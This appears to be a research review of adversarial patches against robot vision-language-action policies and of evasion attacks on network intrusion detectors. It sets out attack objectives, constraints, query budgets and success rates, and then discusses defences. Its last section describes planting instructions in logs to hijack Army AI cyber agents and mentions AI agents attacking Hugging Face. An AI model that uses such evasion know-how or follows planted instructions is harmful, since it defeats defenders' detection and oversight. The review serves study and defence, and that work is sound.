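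Most of the tests below use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household tasks. It has four suites of ten tasks each, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. The robot must finish each task within a fixed number of steps, and the limit is highest for Long tasks.

### One pattern on five policies

In *One Patch, Many Policies* (November 2026), Liu, Lin and colleagues tested a 25-centimetre square pattern placed beneath an object the robot has to handle. They designed it using FastWAM, a world-action model whose weights they knew, and tested it on FastWAM and four other policies.

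The attack does not aim for a particular wrong movement, because the tasks call for different ones. It looks for the pattern p that most disturbs the model's internal activity just before the model computes its 32 commands:

maximise over p: average over tasks and viewing conditions of D( activity with p, activity without p )

One version of D measures the angle between the two sets of numbers (cosine distance), and another measures the size of their difference. The researchers designed the patterns using only the ten Long tasks, then ran 100 episodes per suite for each policy and condition. The table gives average success for the cosine version.

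| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Designed patch | Points lost to any patch | Further points lost to the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.25% | 32.5% | 33.25 | 29.75 |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.25% | 36.75% | 6.75 | 55.5 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.75% | 12.5 | 47.25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 50.0% | 8.75 | 37.5 |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.25% | 26.0% | 16.75 | 50.25 |

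The designed patch lowers the success rates of FastWAM and LaWAM by similar amounts, but a control with a random pattern in the same place shows that the design matters much more for LaWAM. FastWAM's success rate falls by 63 points with the designed patch, from 95.5% to 32.5%, and by 33.25 points with the random one, so more than half the damage comes from having any patch there. LaWAM's success rate falls by 62.25 points with the designed patch but only 6.75 with the random one.

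Compared with a random patch, the designed patches lowered success by the fewest percentage points on FastWAM, even though it was the policy the attacker knew. This is partly because FastWAM had fewer successes left to lose under a random patch. Of the runs that succeeded with a random patch, the designed patches eliminated 48% on FastWAM and between 43% and 66% on the other policies. They made no clear difference on FastWAM's Spatial tasks, where success was 55% with the random patch and 49% or 58% with the two designed ones.

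The patch's position mattered as much as its pattern. When Liu and colleagues moved the cosine pattern to the lower right of the table, FastWAM succeeded in 85.75% of runs, so the designed pattern did less harm there than a random one beneath the object. Across the five policies, success rates ranged from 50.5% to 91% with the pattern at any of the three table positions.

The patch's position also determines which object the robot mishandles. Six of the Long tasks involve two movable objects, and the researchers placed the unchanged pattern beneath the second. Only 7 of 300 runs succeeded. In 90% of the failed runs, the robot had handled the first object correctly. This part of the study didn't test a random patch, so it doesn't show how much of the effect depended on the pattern's design.

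These figures all come from simulation, and they depend on the simulator supplying the exact camera settings, scene depth and object positions used in the design process. In a real workshop, the attacker would have to measure or guess these values, then place a sheet about as wide as a dinner plate under the right object. Liu and colleagues also printed both patterns and report that the patterns disrupted a physical robot, but they put the set-up and results in a supplement, so the paper itself gives no physical success rate.

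### Policies the attacker has never seen

Liu and colleagues' results show stronger transfer than earlier work. Lu, Yu and colleagues had designed a patch on OpenVLA to push the image features as far as possible from their normal values. They expected the patch to work on other policies because different policies represent images in related ways. They found that a linear formula could predict about 65% of the variation in one policy's features from another's.

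In simulation, the patch cut the success rate of an OpenVLA-OFT model trained on all four suites from 98.25% to 5.75%. For versions trained on one suite each, it cut the rate from 97% to 43.5%. It had little effect on π0, which has a different architecture and training data, lowering its success rate from 92% to 86%.

Lu, Yu and colleagues label a second set of results "physical", in which success fell to 40.25%, 61.5% and 83.5% respectively. These results also come from the simulator, but are called physical because the researchers designed the patch on a model trained with recordings of real robots.

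π0's success rate dropped by 6 to 8.5 points, less than the 16.75-point drop caused by a random patch in Liu and colleagues' tests. Placement may explain this, because Lu, Yu and colleagues chose positions that did not hide any objects. When Liu and colleagues adapted this older attack to FastWAM and put the pattern beneath the object, π0's success rate fell to 49%. They changed both the stand-in model and the position, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

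### Patches from a few frames of video

An attacker may see only the start of a robot's task. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) designed patches from the first 10 to 40 frames of a run, then applied them to all the remaining frames. The attack needs information from inside the model. It places the patch where the model's attention is strongest, shifts that attention away from the objects named in the instruction, and pushes the arm towards sharply curved movements.

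With 10 frames, the simulated robot failed in 59% of runs on average, and with 30 frames it failed in 81%. Wang, Han and colleagues count every failed run as a success for the attack, although OpenVLA often fails without one. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) report in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that, without a patch, it fails in 23.5% of runs on average and 46.3% on Long tasks. The two set-ups may differ, however, since one of the rival attacks that Wang, Han and colleagues tested produced a failure rate of only 12% on Long tasks.

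Designing a patch from 30 frames took about 50 seconds on a powerful graphics processor. At 20 steps per second, the longest LIBERO run lasts only 26 seconds. The simulator can be paused until the patch is ready, but a real attacker would probably have to use it the next time the robot did the same task.

### Ordinary-looking patches that choose the movement

Most adversarial patches look like coloured noise, which a person might notice on a workbench. Han and colleagues start from an ordinary picture and alter it with a diffusion model, an image generator that builds a picture by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, they adjust the picture to make the robot perform a chosen action, such as staying still, while keeping it close to the original so that it still looks natural. On six computed measures of image quality, their patches came closer to the unaltered scene than older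 patches did, but these measures do not show whether a person would notice the patches.

The simulated OpenVLA robot failed in every run when the attacker had white-box access, and in 86% of runs when the attacker had black-box access and could see only the commands the robot would carry out. The unaltered picture alone raised the failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5%, so it accounts for 16 of the 62.5 percentage points added in the black-box test. That test used about 205,000 queries per patch, whereas about 1,000 can be enough to fool an image classifier.

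Han and colleagues measured the share of the robot's steps that matched the action the attacker had chosen. It rose from 25% without a patch to 82% with white-box access and 67% with black-box access. They conclude that the optimised pattern, not the mere presence of a patch, caused the freezing. But the comparison did not include the unaltered picture, which might also confuse the robot and make it stop more often.

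### Effects that outlast the patch

In *Beyond Patch Removal*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a robot recovers after the patch is removed. They used a method that Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*. The method disrupts the match between image and instruction, and it requires no knowledge of the target model's architecture. Wu and colleagues inserted the patch digitally into the simulated camera images.

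They let the patch act on OpenVLA-OFT for a set time, saved the exact state of the simulation, removed the patch and let the robot continue for its remaining steps. They timed this from when the patch first changed the robot's commands clearly more than a random patch would. Five chunks of commands last two seconds.

A low recovery rate could mean only that the robot's errors were large. The researchers therefore ran two controls without a patch, in which they added errors of the same size directly to the robot's commands. In one, the direction of the error changed at random with each chunk, and in the other it stayed the same throughout the run. The table shows how often the robot still finished its task after five chunks of disturbance.

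| Earlier disturbance | Long tasks | Goal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Random patch | 95.7% | 93.3% |
| Equal errors, changing direction | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Equal errors, fixed direction | 87.0% | 85.4% |
| Designed patch | 36.2% | 39.3% |

Neither the size of the errors nor a steady push in one direction explains the difference. Wu and colleagues did not identify the cause. The patch may push the arm in directions that are especially harmful for the task, whereas the control's fixed direction was random. On Long tasks, the arm spent 8.9 steps touching the scene after the designed patch and 3.9 after the random one.

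No object left the workspace, and every failed run ended because the robot ran out of steps, so the damage was not obviously irreversible. A longer time limit might have raised the recovery rates.

The original OpenVLA, which predicts one command at a time, did even worse. After the same two seconds, it recovered in 3% of runs with the designed patch and 42% with the random one.

### Printed patches on physical arms

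Wang, Han and colleagues ran the most informative physical test. They printed an 18-centimetre patch, fixed it to a rigid support in the workspace, roughly facing the overhead camera, and had OpenVLA control an industrial arm. They ran each task 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it.

| Task | Success without a patch | Success with the printed patch |
|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle into a pot | 72% | 12% |
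| Move a toy tiger between bowls | 58% | 8% |

These drops are much too large to be due to chance. However, the researchers did not try a random printed patch, and simulated tests of OpenVLA give conflicting results on how much a random patch would matter. For one test in the table, reported in *RECLAIM*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) shuffled the pixels of a designed patch to get a harmless pattern with the same colours.

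| Test, all in simulation | Patch without a design | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, Long tasks only | Random pattern | 54% | 24% |
| Han and colleagues | Ordinary picture | 76.5% | 60.5% |
| Lu, Yu and colleagues | Random noise | 76.5% | 72% |
| Zhu, Guo and colleagues | Shuffled pixels | 69% | 70% |

If a random printed patch caused a 30-point drop on the physical arm, as in the first row, the design would account for only half of the 60-point drop on the bottle task. If a random patch caused no drop, as in the last row, the design would account for all 60 points.

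The other physical tests are demonstrations. Lu, Yu and colleagues tested three tasks three times each with the patch in view, and the robot failed every time. They suggest that physical robots are harder to disrupt than simulated ones because the controller smooths the arm's path and the mechanism can absorb some wrong commands. The physical scenes were also more cluttered and blurred.

Han and colleagues tested the printed patch on a Franka arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when they brought the patch into view, resumed when they took it away, and stopped again when they put it back. This is compatible with the lasting effects Wu and colleagues found, because an arm that freezes doesn't change the scene and so has little to recover from.

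### Defences and what they cost

Simple image filters barely help. In Wang, Han and colleagues' simulations, compressing or blurring each image lowered the failure rate from 81% to about 80%. Han and colleagues' patches still made 90% of OpenVLA runs fail under the heaviest compression tested.

Retraining works better if it takes effect early. Wu and colleagues used states produced by attacks to train an add-on to OpenVLA-OFT to give the right commands while the patch was still visible. On Long tasks, the robot succeeded in 47% of runs when the add-on took over one action chunk after the attack began to work, 21% when it took over after five, and 8% without it. Success without an attack stayed at 93%, though this was measured on only 30 episodes per training run. Ordinary adversarial training did about equally well, so the attack-produced states brought no clear benefit.

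Zhu, Guo and colleagues' defence, RECLAIM, needs no retraining. It looks for places in the image, away from the robot's own arm and gripper, that keep drawing the model's attention. It then tries covering, blurring or filling in each place, and keeps the edit that best reduces the attention there and makes the model's commands more certain. Against one attack, RECLAIM raised OpenVLA's success rate in simulation from 0% to 53%. On a second policy, NORA, it raised the rate only from 37% to 40%. The study tested four existing attacks, none of them designed to evade RECLAIM.

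The defence also reduced success on Long tasks when there was no attack. With no patch in view, success fell from 50% to 30% (20 runs each). With a harmless shuffled patch, it fell from 43% to 18% (60 runs each). The defence preserved clean performance on the other three suites.

The average time per command doubled, from 265 to 549 milliseconds, because RECLAIM does its full search at every twentieth step, which takes 5.9 seconds. The steps in between are as fast as usual. A slow-moving arm might tolerate a six-second pause, but the pause would be dangerous near people or moving objects. Most of Wu and colleagues' robots no longer recovered after two seconds, about a third as long as this pause.

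*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical guarantee instead. It uses a fixed set of masks, chosen so that at least one completely covers any patch up to a given size, wherever it is in the image. The software applies one mask and computes a movement, then adds each of the other masks in turn and recomputes. It certifies a movement only if all these results agree closely with the first. One of the masks must have hidden the patch completely, so the certified movement is close to one that the patch could not have influenced. This holds for any pattern, including one designed by an attacker who knows the defence.

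The developers use runs without an attack to set a tolerance for how close the movements must be. A loose tolerance rejects fewer normal runs but lets the patch influence the movements more. The guarantee covers only the movements, so the robot may still fail its task if the model performs badly with parts of the image hidden, as it might when a mask covers both a patch and the object on top of it. The guarantee also requires the patch to stay within the size limit in every camera view. This is hard to ensure for a camera on the wrist, because a patch beneath the target appears larger as the gripper approaches.

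The repeated predictions take a lot of computing time. With nine masks, one decision takes 11 to 91 predictions. Zhu, Guo and colleagues measured 265 milliseconds per prediction for OpenVLA, so a decision would take about 3 to 24 seconds if the computer made the predictions one after another. If no movement passes the check, the software returns the best candidate without a certificate, and the operator must decide in advance whether the robot should carry it out or stop.

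## Network intrusion detectors and disguised traffic

An intrusion detector is software that classifies network traffic as normal or hostile. Attackers produce part of that traffic, so they can get an altered input to the detector more easily than they can hold a printed pattern in front of a camera. But they have less freedom in what they alter, because the traffic must still be a valid exchange between computers and still carry out the attack. Many early studies changed only the numbers that describe the traffic, not the traffic itself. In 2025, a team sent real disguised packets to six research detectors on a test bench, and each detector missed over 90% of the hostile flows. No public test appears to show the same on a military network.

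### From packets to a row of numbers

Computers send data in packets. Each packet has a header, with addresses and other delivery information, and usually some content. A flow is the series of packets that two programs exchange in one conversation. Many detectors use only a summary of the flow and never read the content. The summary is a row of numbers, called features, such as the flow's duration, the number of packets and bytes sent each way, and the length of the gaps between packets. These detectors also work on encrypted traffic, because encryption hides the content but leaves sizes and timing visible.

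Before classification, the software usually puts every feature on a scale from 0 to 1:

scaled value = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

If flows in the training data lasted between 0 and 100 seconds, a duration of two seconds is scaled to 0.02. A category such as the protocol becomes several columns, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others.

Some detectors learn from rows labelled normal or hostile. Anomaly detectors learn only what normal traffic looks like and raise an alert when a row differs too much from it. Neither kind has to be a neural network. A decision tree, for instance, applies a series of tests, such as whether the flow contains more than 5,000 bytes. It has no useful gradient, because adding a few bytes doesn't change the result until the total crosses a threshold. An attacker can still find changes that evade the tree by trial and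 error.

### West Point's search for rows that pass

In *Adversarial Machine Learning in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2020), Alhajjar, Maxwell and Bastian of the Army Cyber Institute at West Point tested this kind of search on two public data sets. NSL-KDD is a revised version of a 1999 collection, and its normal traffic no longer resembles that of modern networks. UNSW-NB15, from 2015, has more recent attacks. The researchers took the hostile rows from each test set (12,828 from NSL-KDD and 45,328 from UNSW-NB15) and looked for changes that would make a detector classify them as normal.

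They let the search alter only some of the features, 29 in NSL-KDD and 23 in UNSW-NB15. The protocol had to stay the same, because changing it would break the connection. Most of the other numbers could only go up, since a sender can always add empty packets but may not be able to leave out real ones. Within those limits, the search solved

maximise over permitted changes δ: probability that the panel gives to "normal" for x + δ

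where x is the hostile row and the panel is a group of four detectors that vote. The researchers compared three methods:

- A genetic algorithm keeps a population of 100 altered rows, swaps parts between them, makes random changes and favours the rows that score best.
- Particle swarm optimisation moves 200 candidate rows through the range of possible values, each one drawn towards its own best result and the group's best.
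- A generative adversarial network trains one neural network to produce altered rows and a second to tell them from normal ones.

As a control, they raised up to 15 randomly chosen features by random amounts, tried this 250 times per row and recorded the best result. They then ran the altered rows through the panel's four detectors and seven others. The table gives the average share of hostile rows that these 11 detectors classified as normal.

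| Change to the hostile rows | NSL-KDD | UNSW-NB15 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 5% |
| Random | 58% | 63% |
| Particle swarm | 57% | 63% |
| Genetic algorithm | 66% | 74% |
| Generative network | 66% | 50% |

Random changes caused most of the damage, outperforming the particle swarm on the older data and the generative network on the newer data. They were also allowed far fewer attempts than the genetic algorithm, which could evaluate up to 100,000 candidates for each row, and the swarm, which could evaluate up to 20,000, although both could stop early.

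The genetic algorithm looks like the best method overall, but its advantage nearly disappears on detectors outside the panel.

| Detectors | Random | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD, the panel's four | 72% | 87% |
| NSL-KDD, seven others | 51% | 54% |
| UNSW-NB15, the panel's four | 55% | 85% |
| UNSW-NB15, seven others | 68% | 67% |

So the algorithm had mostly learned the weaknesses of the four detectors that guided it. The generative network did transfer to the seven other detectors on the older data, where it beat random changes by 14 points, but on the newer data it did 11 points worse than random.

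On UNSW-NB15, the particle swarm's rows passed two detectors outside the panel, gradient boosting and bagging, about 98% of the time. Alhajjar and colleagues cite this as evidence of transfer, but the evidence is weak because these detectors fail on almost any unfamiliar row, and random rows passed them 99% of the time. The swarm's result on a third detector, linear discriminant analysis, is better evidence, at 86% compared with 55% for random changes.

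Some changes made the traffic easier to catch. On NSL-KDD, logistic regression missed 38% of the unaltered hostile rows but only 14% of those altered by the swarm. The researchers had not tuned any of the detectors, and a model that misses more than a third of ordinary attacks would be a poor choice for a real network. They advise against using decision trees and support vector machines in mission-critical systems. Their figures for decision trees fit this advice, since random changes alone got 91% and almost 100% of rows past them.

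### Numbers that match no traffic

The West Point team altered rows in a table without sending any packets. The main objection to studies of this kind is that an altered row may describe traffic that cannot exist. For example, a search might find that a detector would accept a two-second flow of 10 packets if it lasted three seconds and ran at eight packets per second. But 10 packets over three seconds is about 3.3 packets per second, so no real flow could have both values.

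| Feature | Original flow | Altered numbers | Real packets at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 2 s | 3 s | 3 s |
| Packets per second | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Packets | 10 | 10 | 24 |
| Bytes | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,560 |
| Average packet size | 600 bytes | 600 bytes | 273 bytes |

The altered row is inconsistent, because eight packets per second for three seconds makes 24 packets, not 10. The attacker would have to add 14 packets to send such a flow. Even an empty packet needs a header of at least 40 bytes on an ordinary internet connection, so the 14 packets would add at least 560 bytes and cut the average packet size by more than half. The search never tested the resulting row on the detector, which might well flag it.

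*Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS* (Jin and Apostolaki, 2024) gives an even clearer example, in which a gradient attack raises the shortest gap between packets above the longest one. The attack changes each feature as if it were independent of the others, which works for pixels but not for features that software computes from the same packets.

A row of traffic data can be consistent and still be useless to an attacker, who can delay or add packets but does not control the victim's replies. Some changes also defeat the purpose of the attack. A flood that overwhelms a server at 10,000 packets per second would pass as normal at 10 per second, but it would do no harm.

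The West Point limits rule out some impossible rows. For example, they keep the protocol fixed and ensure that paired shares add up to 1 where they must. But the researchers chose the limits by expert judgement, and the constraints they list don't require a rate to match the count and duration it is calculated from. *Flow-based detection and proxy-based evasion*, also from 2020, notes that there was no established way to convert altered flow numbers back into packets.

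Later attacks aimed to produce more realistic traffic. *Generating Practical Adversarial Network Traffic Flows Using NIDSGAN* (Zolbayar, 2022) constrained the generator with rules about realistic network behaviour. The resulting flows evaded two neural-network detectors 99% of the time with white-box access, 85% with black-box access and 70% with more restricted black-box access. *Deep PackGen* (2023) altered packets instead of flow features and aimed to keep the packets working.

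### Packets that satisfy every rule

Jin and Apostolaki's tool, PANTS, combines a gradient attack with a constraint solver, software that either finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions or proves that none exist. The gradient attack produces target values for the features. PANTS ranks these by how far each is from the feature's original value, assuming that the largest changes matter most. It then uses the solver to look for a sequence of packets that meets the first target and obeys the rules of the network and the limits on the attacker. If the solver finds one, PANTS adds the next target; if none exists, it drops that target and continues. Finally, it recomputes the features from the finished packets and checks whether the classifier misclassifies them.

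The rules are simple inequalities. In one of the paper's two scenarios, the attacker controls one end of the connection and may delay packets by a total of at most 20% of the flow's original duration. Suppose three packets have gaps that add up to 0.9 seconds, an average of 0.3. The attacker may add at most 0.18 seconds, so the average gap can't exceed (0.9 + 0.18)/3 = 0.36 seconds. If the gradient attack produces an average gap of 0.5, the solver finds that no such flow exists. This attacker may also insert up to 20 packets and pad a fifth of the existing ones. In the other scenario, the attacker is somewhere along the route and can only delay packets.

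Counting only flows that obey all these rules, PANTS fooled the classifiers for a median of 35% of the original flows, compared with 20% for Amoeba, an earlier method that learns by trial and error, and 10% for BAP, which relies on gradients. Results varied between models. In one example, an attacker at one end of the connection could fool a transformer with 99.8% of flows and a simpler neural network with 81%.

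These classifiers recognised VPN traffic, identified mobile apps and estimated the quality of video calls, but none looked for attacks. The study shows that there are many ways to mislead a traffic classifier under realistic constraints, but hostile traffic may allow fewer changes than a video call. The researchers compared PANTS only with other designed methods, not with random changes, which had worked so well at West Point.

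Defenders can use such a tool mainly to produce training examples. Jin and Apostolaki found that training on impossible rows lowers accuracy and adds little protection, because the model learns to resist inputs it will never receive. Training on the flows PANTS generates improved robustness by 52.7% on their measure. They report no loss of accuracy, although the lowest score among their VPN classifiers fell from 89% to 86%.

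### Real packets on a test bench

The strongest published evidence that attack detectors can be evaded comes from Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*. Their system, NetMasquerade, sends actual packets. They assume an attacker outside the network who knows nothing about the detector but can find out whether a given flow got through.

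NetMasquerade has two parts. One is a model that learned what ordinary traffic looks like from more than a million flows recorded on an internet backbone. Its training resembled that of a language model: the researchers hid some packet sizes and gaps, and the model learned to fill them in. The other is a policy that decides where in a hostile flow to change the timing or insert a filler packet, and the first model then supplies an ordinary-looking value for that place. The policy learns from a reward

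reward = (1 if the flow gets through) − (penalty for altering the flow) − (penalty for weakening the attack)

shown here in simplified form. It makes at most ten changes per flow and leaves the content of the original packets alone.

The researchers replayed recordings of 12 attacks, including network scans, floods, botnet traffic and attacks on websites, against six detectors from the research literature. They also ran two controls that made the same number of changes at random, one altering only the timing and the other also inserting packets. The table shows the average share of hostile flows that each detector missed.

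| Detector | Random timing | Random timing and packets | NetMasquerade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 11% | 52% | 99% |
| FlowLens | 18% | 53% | 97% |
| NetBeacon | 19% | 39% | 98% |
| Recurrent network | 13% | 45% | 98% |
| Neural network on flow features | 22% | 50% | 96% |
| Kitsune | 12% | 42% | 92% |

Averaged over the six, NetMasquerade got 97% of flows through, while the stronger control got 47% through. The attack's design therefore accounts for about half of its success, a much clearer effect than at West Point. The control's 47% is also a concern for defenders, because anyone can insert random packets.

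Liu and colleagues also checked whether the disguise makes an attack less effective, but only for two kinds of flood attack, whose effect depends on their rate. The disguise hardly changed the distribution of bandwidth. For the other ten attacks, they inferred that the attack still works because the original packets still arrive. They replayed recorded traffic, so they did not observe a disguised attack succeed against a target computer.

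Amoeba, the trial-and-error method that Jin and Apostolaki also tested, came close to NetMasquerade on some detectors. Although it works on packets, the traffic it produces can still fail in a real attack. It splits and pads packets in ways that the receiving computer must undo, which a victim's computer would not do, and in a few cases it produced packets of illegal size.

The most important assumption is that the attacker can learn whether a flow got through. NetMasquerade typically needs 1,000 to 2,000 trial flows. Against NetBeacon, it reached 36% of its final success rate after 200 and 89% after 1,000. The detector sits in the path of the traffic and blocks whatever it classifies as hostile, so the attacker can infer from a missing reply that a flow failed. A detector that only monitors traffic and alerts an analyst gives no such feedback. Blocking attacks immediately therefore gives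 the attacker a way to practise. A defender could make the feedback less useful by delaying some blocks or applying them inconsistently, but that would also let some attacks through, and Liu and colleagues' results don't show how much it would help.

*NetGuise* (2026) continues the research on disguise, focusing on classifiers that decide early in a flow. Defences have also begun to address changes to the packets themselves, rather than only to the numerical features computed from them. Jin and Apostolaki point out that BARS, an earlier method with a mathematical guarantee, covers only small changes to these features, and that inserting a single packet can change them by more. In *CertTA*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer a newer guarantee, which they describe as suitable for many kinds of model and flow representation.

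### Tests connected with commercial products

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Two of its cases concern network detection, and both come from researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, who were testing the kind of technology their company makes.

*Evasion of Deep Learning Detector for Malware C&C Traffic*, a record copied in PromptRiskDB, describes a study of a model that looks for command-and-control traffic, the messages between malware and the people who run it. Researchers built a stand-in for a company's product from a published design. They trained it on data similar to the product's, and it performed about as well. They then queried the stand-in and adjusted hostile samples until it accepted them.

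The other case involves the domain names that botnets generate automatically so that infected machines can find their controllers. A detector is meant to tell these names from ordinary ones. Researchers altered the names with a general method, and PromptRiskDB's *Botnet Domain Generation Algorithm (DGA) Detection Evasion* records that a publicly available neural network's detection rate fell from over 70% to under 25% on 16 botnet families.

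These cases do not show successful attacks on products. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities that reproduces the cases, lists Palo Alto Networks' malware detection system as the affected system in the first case, but the researchers attacked a stand-in, and the record gives no result for the product. A product may also have other checks around the model, such as lists of known hostile addresses.

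A third ATLAS case comes closer to a real target but involves files, not traffic. Researchers used gradients from a substitute model to alter malware files while keeping the harmful part intact, then tested the files on an antimalware model whose internals they could not see. Most evaded it, according to PromptRiskDB. Files are easier to disguise than network flows because an attacker can often add unused data to a file without affecting how it runs.

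### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Researchers created all of these attacks. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that criminals rarely use such methods because simpler ones work. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no real incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also conducted the phishing study described near the start, in which most of the fraudulent web pages that confused the detector simply looked unlike anything in its training data.

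Their explanation is that an attacker picks the method that achieves the goal with the fewest resources. Researchers usually measure those resources by counting queries, which leaves out people's time. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at the main security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

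Apruzzese and colleagues add that a model is only one part of a working system. Facebook's spam detection, for example, passes events through several layers. The early layers stop bulk attempts, such as attacks that need many queries, and only a few events reach the deep-learning models at the end. The verdict also arrives late, so an attacker can't easily connect it with a particular attempt.

*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that attacks on intrusion detectors are least practical when the models keep changing, since an attack prepared for last month's model may not work on this month's. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders can't normally query a detector, and that an attacker is more likely to make simple changes blindly. It concludes that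 most defences against gradient attacks achieve too little to justify the burden they add.

Jin and Apostolaki reply that network operators should prepare for the worst case and not count on an attacker's ignorance. The argument about gradients also doesn't apply to much of the evidence. West Point's evolutionary searches used no gradients against the detectors, and neither did NetMasquerade, which relied only on whether each flow got through. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could follow the same procedure as a gradient attack but try random changes and keep the best. The paper assumes this would work but doesn't test it. In its experiments, the gradient was good at identifying which places to change, so using it presumably saves attempts.

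The lack of incidents is also weak evidence, because an attack that evades detection may never enter a database. Apruzzese and colleagues answer their own question with "We cannot prove it (yet)" near the end of their 2023 slides.

For a military network, the economic argument that attackers prefer the easiest method that works is stronger than the claim about gradients. A foreign intelligence service can spend months preparing, but it too will use a stolen password rather than disguise a flow if the password is enough. Attacks may also be starting to require less expertise. US officials now warn that even low-level attackers use AI to probe networks, and software that automates trial and error would make the more elaborate attacks easier. It therefore makes sense to test blind random changes first, then searches that use whatever feedback the real system reveals, and finally gradient attacks,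 as an estimate of the worst case.

### Hiding in the baseline or at the bottom of the list

Bastian's 2022 presentation for the US Army Cyber Institute considers a whole five-stage pipeline rather than a detector alone. Software collects data from sensors on the network and on individual computers, picks out the streams worth analysing, generates alerts, ranks them by severity and priority, and suggests actions to a human analyst. Bastian lists three ways to attack the pipeline but gives no measurements.

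An anomaly detector compares traffic with a baseline of past activity. An attacker already inside the network can shift that baseline by adding variations to the activity while the software is still learning from it. Suppose a computer sends an average of 100 megabytes a night, with a standard deviation of 10, and the software raises an alert above 130, three standard deviations over the average. The attacker sends an extra 10 megabytes each night, which rarely triggers an alert. When the software next updates its baseline, the average is 110 and the threshold is 140. If the attacker adds another 10 megabytes a night before each of the next two updates, the threshold reaches 160, and a transfer of 150 megabytes no longer raises an alert.

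An attacker can carry out this kind of poisoning by behaving in a certain way where the sensors can see it, without breaking into the training data. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023) describes poisoning as often remarkably hard with data as constrained as network flows, but it presents an attack that plants a trigger in a traffic classifier by altering a small share of the training data without changing the labels.

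Bastian recommends removing attacks from the baseline traffic, but this requires recognising them, which is what the detector is meant to do. Comparing each new baseline with a much older one might help, because small changes accumulate over time. In the example, the average rises by 30% over three updates. However, networks also change for harmless reasons, and Bastian notes that the data quickly goes out of date and has to be collected again.

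The attacker can also leave the baseline alone and change the hostile traffic until it looks normal, as NetMasquerade does. The usual measure of the damage is recall, the share of hostile flows that the detector catches. A detector with 95% recall misses 5 of every 100 hostile flows. If the disguise cuts recall to 40%, the detector misses 60.

An intrusion usually involves several flows, and an analyst may need only one alert to start investigating. At 40% recall, a detector would miss all five flows of a five-flow intrusion about 8% of the time (0.6⁵) if its misses were independent. The misses are probably correlated, because the same disguise covers all five flows, so the real chance could be as high as 60%.

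In Bastian's third attack, the attacker learns which activity produces high-risk alerts and avoids it. The detector may still raise an alert, but one ranked too low for anyone to act on. Suppose the detector again catches 95 of the same 100 hostile flows, but analysts have time only for the top of the list, which contains 40 of those 95 alerts. Then 60 hostile flows go unexamined, as many as when recall fell to 40%. Testing the detector alone would still show 95% recall. Evaluators therefore need to count how many hostile flows analysts examine when the list also contains a realistic number of other alerts.

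It is harder for an attacker to learn the ranking than to learn what a blocking detector lets through, because only the defenders see the list. To build a stand-in model, an attacker would also have to copy several stages of data processing, which Bastian considers a substantial job. The same complexity hampers defenders, since the pipeline may include commercial products whose makers don't reveal how they work. Bastian also recommends adversarial training and differential privacy, which adds randomness so that a model reveals little about its training data. Differential privacy makes the defenders' network harder to study but does not directly stop disguised traffic.

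### From ranking alerts to acting on them

In Bastian's pipeline, a person makes the decision, but the US Army is now building AI agents that could make some of these decisions themselves. In August, *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) reported on Project Griffin, a pilot programme for agents that read the Army's network sensors and respond to attacks faster than people can. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said the agents would respond with a human operator, or perhaps in the future on their own. The Army received more than 100 proposals and planned to announce two awards in mid-October.

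*ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a second effort, which is already on the network. Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 with nearly a dozen people, and has since planned an entire cyber protection team of AI agents. The agents train in an isolated environment before they work on the Army's part of the Pentagon's network. People check their work, retrain them and gradually loosen their restrictions. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said that none of the agents had so far strayed. That is mildly reassuring about accidents, but it doesn't show how the agents would behave if an enemy tried to mislead them.

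A false alert in the older pipeline wastes an analyst's time. An agent that acts on one automatically might cut off a server that the Army needs, so an attacker could do harm by sending traffic designed to look hostile. The Army's requirements for Griffin include confidence thresholds that administrators can adjust. A high threshold makes the agent harder to trigger this way, but it also makes it easier for disguised traffic to get through, because the attacker only has to keep the agent's confidence below the threshold.

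The concern about token costs, the price of the text a language model processes, suggests that the agents rely on such models. If so, attackers could also plant instructions in the web addresses they request and the names of the files they send, which end up in the logs a network agent reads. A language model may follow these instructions as if they came from its operator, which the NIST taxonomy calls indirect prompt injection. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, warned companies in August that vulnerable agents would leave the Army more exposed than before. He called the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents a reality check, although nobody had tricked those agents through their data.

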